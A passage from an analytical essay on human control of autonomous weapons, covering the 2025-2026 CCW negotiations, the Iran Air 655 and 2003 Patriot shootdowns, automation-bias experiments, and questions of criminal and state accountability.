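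### What states wrote in 2025 and 2026

States have debated these positions in the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that drafts possible rules on autonomous weapons. Between 2024 and 2026, its task was to formulate elements of an "instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a working draft after each round of talks.

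The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contains wording on which the group had provisionally agreed. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed to ensure" that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law, including distinction, proportionality and precautions. The draft lists five measures by which states "should" provide it:

- A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and there is due regard for ethical considerations.
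- Effects that the users can adequately anticipate and control, for example through limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- No significant change to the mission parameters by the system itself without human intervention.
- A way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or neutralises itself.
- A defined perimeter, and use against military objects only.

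This ties control to compliance with existing law, much as Crootof would, but it does not quite make control optional for a machine that complies without it. The drafters wrote that control is needed, without limiting the requirement to weapons that would otherwise break the law. A government that accepted the sentence could therefore hardly defend the sentry gun by pointing to its accuracy alone, though it could still argue that very little control was "context-appropriate" for such a reliable gun. The reference to ethical considerations is the only part of the control provisions that clearly goes beyond compliance.

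The draft was shorter by the summer. In August, the ICRC commented on a July version in which paragraph 36 required human judgement and control and four sub-paragraphs specified how to exercise it. The ICRC called this level of detail essential, but objected that the chair had removed the restriction of targets to military objectives by nature, a restriction it traced to the last of the five December measures. It also objected that the draft still did not prohibit weapons that target people. It wanted the restriction and this prohibition added so that the text would not "merely restate" international humanitarian law.

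On 3 September, in the last week of talks, In den Bosch presented a new draft with further cuts, including the removal of a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Some delegations had rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and In den Bosch thought "should" might weaken duties that states already had. The paragraphs on the human role were so contentious that delegates discussed them in an informal session that evening.

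At the same meeting, the Swiss delegate said Switzerland would check whether the text preserved existing obligations "without weakening, qualifying, or interpreting them". This test is close to Crootof's floor, although she wants to limit how states interpret one standard and Switzerland was judging a whole document. Portugal's delegate said the group was neither codifying law nor developing new law.

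The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Presenting it to the preparatory meeting the following week, In den Bosch described a requirement for control and human judgment "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict", and a specification of how to exercise it. The purpose is the same as in December, so on this point the report is closer to Crootof than to the campaigners. One difference is that In den Bosch put "control" before "human judgment", as did Türkiye's delegate on the day of adoption. The change may matter if it was deliberate, because "human" no longer clearly applies to "control".

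Türkiye went further in limiting what the words mean. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said a few hours before the adoption that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate added that even the paragraphs with "must" bind each state only to the extent of its existing obligations, and that accepting them does not mean recognising them as settled custom. This reservation has practical consequences because Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I.

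No delegation contradicted the statement when In den Bosch asked for further comments. The statement is still one government's interpretation, and others may read the text more broadly. But it is direct evidence against the claim that human control is a duty under customary law, because that government accepted the wording only on the condition that it created no new duty.

The definition of an autonomous weapon also affects which weapons the control requirement covers. Paragraph 25, which the law scholar Aurel Sari discusses in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), applies to systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator and with loss of life as the result. In den Bosch explained to the delegates that a "specific group of targets" means one that the attackers have picked out themselves, such as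 a particular formation. The definition therefore seems to exclude a munition sent against one known convoy, but it includes one that searches a valley for any tank.

Several newspapers reported that states had weakened the text. Morales (2026) wrote in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, published in the Spanish daily *Público*, that the UN had defined autonomous weapons but weakened the control over them. The South Korean weekly 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) reported that the text no longer included wording on human control and protection. The director of Stop Killer Robots, as the Campaign now calls itself, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the agreement, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

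The drafts and debates largely support this. The restriction on targets disappeared between December and July, and the paragraph on manufacturing disappeared in September. Austria's delegate later complained of deleted paragraphs and of changes, some of them "fundamental," that a few delegations had demanded at the last minute. But the requirement of control survived. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch expressed disappointment that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

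### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, was to decide whether to start such negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, described two plans. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the responsible committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of the talks.

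Many states supported a legally binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the count halfway through the conference, and on 18 November the ICRC appealed to states to act at once so that people would keep meaningful control over force. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

The talks ran through the night and ended shortly before five in the morning on 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report, attributes the failure to Russian objections. States settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that, in the *Guardian*'s words, "may not carry any legal obligations". In The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the news agency AFP described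 the result more favourably, as a path towards an international agreement. AFP also noted that most states favoured a binding agreement, while countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant.

The drafting will continue until 2028, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), and the experts are to recommend whether the result should be binding. Crootof had expected states to adopt a standard first and work out its content later. So far, states have instead agreed on a good deal of detail about human control without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

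## Whether more human control protects civilians and secures accountability

The texts that states negotiated in 2025 and 2026 treat human control as a way to make weapons comply with the law. Crootof thinks it often does this but can also leave civilians less safe. She also denies that human control would close the accountability gap. Her safety argument depends largely on how people behave when operating weapons, and her accountability argument on what international criminal law means by a "wilful" act.

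### Weapons that learn

In *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, Hua (2020) takes the point about safety further than Crootof does. Hua discusses future weapons that would choose targets by machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data or improves by trial and error instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians but does not define that term. Hua thinks it is far from clear that this duty requires any minimum of human control. The duty's purpose is to spare civilians, so control matters only where it helps to do that.

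Hua gives several reasons why more human control might not help. A learning system could process far more intelligence than a person can, and faster. Its reasoning may be so opaque that a supervisor cannot tell a sound decision from a malfunction. A supervisor might also step in at the wrong moment. Suppose a weapon is about to strike a target where ten civilians would die, and a supervisor switches to another target that looks more clearly lawful but where more civilians would die. (Hua writes "less than ten" for the second toll, evidently a slip, since the argument only works if the toll is higher.) Hua concludes that the duty of care would then require shielding the weapon from human control.

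The example assumes that the weapon predicts civilian deaths better than its supervisor does. Hua cites AlphaGo Zero as evidence that this may become possible. This DeepMind program learned the board game Go by playing against itself and found strong moves that human players had overlooked. But Go has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and every game ends with a clear winner. In a city under attack, information is incomplete, and often nobody knows even afterwards how many of the dead were civilians.

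Instead of human supervision, Hua adopts a test from the lawyer Alan Schuller, which requires that a weapon's compliance with international humanitarian law be reasonably predictable. Hua adds that the weapon should be made to comply as reliably as is feasible, and that testers should try it with many different operators, because some will trust it too much and others will overrule it when it is right. Hua also describes learning weapons as inherently unpredictable, so a weapon that kept learning in the field might fail Schuller's test.

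Hua agrees with the law scholar Peter Margulies that only evidence can show whether human input "is a precaution against civilian casualties or an added risk factor". War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* names ship self-defence as a field where a person in the loop can make a system perform worse. Air defence is also one of Crootof's examples, and there are detailed records of its accidents.

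### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft and ships by radar and directs the ship's weapons. The captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire himself, about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats.

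Many of the mistakes were also human. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an operator picked up a military identification signal from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas and attributed it to the airliner. Aegis had also detected the airliner's civilian signal, but Iranian military aircraft were known to send both kinds. A sailor who checked the flight schedule reported no such flight, partly because the control room was dark and the plane was late.

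Rogers also heard that the aircraft was descending, although the ship's own display showed it climbing. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, trace this error partly to the design of the Aegis system, which had automatically given the airliner a new track number. The old number now belonged to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier, so anyone who looked up that number would have seen an aircraft descending.

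The frigate USS *Sides* had the same radar data but no Aegis, and its captain held fire because the plane was not behaving like a combat aircraft. More automation did not give the *Vincennes* crew a better understanding of what they saw, though they were also under much more pressure.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment* that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. But the Pentagon's investigators, whom Bode and Watts cite, found that Aegis could not determine aircraft types and left that to human judgment. The investigators' account fits the mixed signals better. It also makes the disaster poor evidence for taking people out of the decision, since an automatic launch might have hit the same plane.

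### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In the Patriot cases, the first error was the machine's. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot, an American air defence system, shot down a British Tornado on the night of 22 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. These were two of the system's eleven engagements in the campaign.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Tornado was lost after Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Tornado met the classification criteria as it descended towards its base. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's identification system, which should have marked it as friendly, had failed without the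 crew's knowledge.

The crew had about a minute to notice the mistake. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the airspace. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had little training in spotting false alarms. They followed their rules of engagement and fired. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

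Bode and Watts report that a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. The US Army had become so confident in Patriot's automatic mode that it had reduced its crews' training and experience. It also knew that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but it treated this as a software problem instead of warning the operators. Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile defence system uses lethal force. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army, thinks that little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" is enough to satisfy this requirement.

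However, the Army's next decision supports Crootof. It required Patriot crews to get specific permission from an Air Force authority before firing. According to Hawley, this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to get permission first. The stricter human control protected friendly pilots but weakened the defence of the people the missiles threatened.

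Bode and Watts also catalogued 28 air defence systems and found that several need only about six seconds to engage a target after detecting it. Their conclusion is nearly the opposite of Hua's. Unless operators can understand how the system chooses targets, grasp the situation and question the machine's decisions, Bode and Watts want the law to restrict the weapon rather than relax the demand for control. They think training alone would not be enough, because even good crews face more information than they can judge in the time available.

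Their evidence is limited because they relied on public sources, including manufacturers' claims, and they call the catalogue indicative. They also chose their case studies because something had gone badly wrong, and nobody knows how often an operator has doubted a similar symbol and prevented a disaster.

### How people treat a machine's advice

People sometimes rely too much on automated advice, which psychologists call "automation bias", and sometimes reject good advice because a machine gave it, which they call "algorithm aversion". Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both in 9,000 adults from nine countries. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample.

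Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a pictured aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice, which they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether its source had been tested extensively or was still being tested.

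In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct, and the public did so in 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice alone, the researchers' statistical model gives 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the source had been tested extensively, while the public switched about equally often either way.

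Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion a much bigger problem than bias. The figure probably overstates aversion, because the number of trials suggests that it includes people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had nothing to change. The researchers also note that they cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

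The cadets did better than they would have by simply approving the system's advice, and their training may be one reason, though the study cannot prove it. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that this training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The participants were also in no danger, and about half of the advice they received was wrong. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate. If so, crews may become worse at catching a system's mistakes as the system becomes more accurate.

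Evidence from real targeting mostly concerns speed. With Maven, an American system that uses AI to help identify targets, an Army corps needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had over 2,000 in the Iraq war. According to Kahn and colleagues, such systems also helped the United States quickly strike thousands of targets in Iran in 2026. These figures do not show whether more or fewer civilians died than with slower methods.

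A proper test of Crootof's claim would compare civilian harm from attacks on similar targets in similar surroundings, under different degrees of human control. None of these studies makes that comparison. The Patriot restrictions make her claim credible for defence against fast missiles. Her claim is still a conjecture for weapons that search for targets among civilians, and so is the campaigners' belief that human control would make such weapons safer.

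### The careful operator and the unpredictable weapon

Crootof makes her argument about accountability in a footnote. In her example, a well-trained operator with sufficient information decides to use a well-tested, largely predictable weapon. Because the weapon acts independently, it unexpectedly commits a serious violation, such as attacking a school bus. Investigators can identify the person who was nominally in control, but Crootof argues that no court could convict the operator, the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer, because international criminal law requires wilful action.

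Human Rights Watch argues the opposite, that requiring meaningful human control would avoid the gap by making it possible to impose liability. The disagreement is partly about what control means. Crootof's operator controls the decision to deploy the weapon, which then finds its own targets. If the law required a person to choose each target, as many campaigners want, the weapon could not pick out a bus by itself, and someone who knowingly chose the bus would be guilty of a war crime.

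But someone who honestly mistook the bus for a troop carrier would usually not be convicted. For example, people aboard the *Vincennes* made the decision to fire, and 290 civilians died. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the American defence secretary announced that the crew's mistakes were not due to "culpability or negligence". A memorandum in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) even directed that an administrative censure be withdrawn. Human control makes it easier to find the person who decided, but a conviction also requires a guilty state of mind, which that person may not have had.

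### Whether recklessness is enough

"Wilful" can mean more than "intentional". Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians wilfully. Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary, that word also covers recklessness, meaning that a person accepts a known risk, but not ordinary negligence. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted this reading in 2003, when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo.

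On this reading, a commander who knows that a weapon often confuses buses with armoured vehicles, and still releases it in a town as school ends, could be guilty without wanting any child to die. Such a case would be harder to prosecute at the International Criminal Court, because its statute generally requires intent and knowledge. This means the defendant must at least be aware that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and the court's judges have mostly taken this to exclude recklessness.

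Crootof's operator would probably escape conviction even under the broader reading, because the weapon had tested well and the operator had no serious risk to ignore. Including recklessness therefore narrows the accountability gap but doesn't close it. Human Rights Watch is right to the extent that human control could narrow the gap further, since a commander who has to understand the weapon's weaknesses before using it can hardly claim ignorance of them later.

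The Patriot cases show how this can fail. The Army knew about the classification problem, but the operators who fired did not. Nobody was looking to prosecute a war crime, because the Tornado's crew were allies rather than civilians. But an army could also know of a risk that its operators didn't before an attack that killed civilians. Prosecutors would then find that the people who knew of the risk were not the ones who fired.

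### Making the state pay

Crootof's proposed remedy is an international system of "war torts", which would hold states liable for serious violations of humanitarian law. In domestic law, a tort is a civil wrong for which someone owes compensation, whether or not it is also a crime. The system is meant to deter violations, improve formal recognition of a state's fault and compensate victims. After the attack on the school bus, the families could claim against the state that used the weapon without having to prove that any individual acted wilfully.

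States already owe compensation under article 91 of the Protocol for violations by their armed forces. But victims usually have no court that will hear them, so they depend on their own government to take up the case. Iran did this for the families of those killed on Flight 655, suing the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in 1996, almost eight years after the plane was shot down, and the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

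The 2016 proposal has a weakness in the case it was designed for. If the operator was careful and the weapon well tested, the state could argue that the attack on the bus was a reasonable mistake that violated no rule, so it owed nothing. Crootof's 2022 article, also called "War Torts", avoids this problem by proposing that states pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks as well as unlawful ones. In another essay that year, she argued that the law of war has never offered much to civilians harmed by accident or as lawful collateral damage, and that new weapons make this gap more noticeable.

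This kind of liability would fit her interpretive floor well. A state that has to pay for harm regardless of how it happened has a reason to choose whichever weapon harms fewer civilians, whether or not a person selects the targets. But the states that fight most would have to agree to pay, and a rich one might treat the payments as a routine expense of war. Compensation also does not punish anyone, so it would not satisfy people who want accountability to include the possibility of a trial.

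Someone held responsible for a weapon's mistakes may be unable to prevent them. *Humans in the Loop*, by Crootof, Kaminski and Price, distinguishes the role of correcting errors from that of taking the blame. Correcting errors requires time, information and the authority to refuse, while almost anyone can take the blame. The researcher M. C. Elish, whom Crootof cited in 2016, calls a person blamed for errors they had little power to prevent a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Patriot lieutenant decided to fire but had little chance of catching the computer's mistake.
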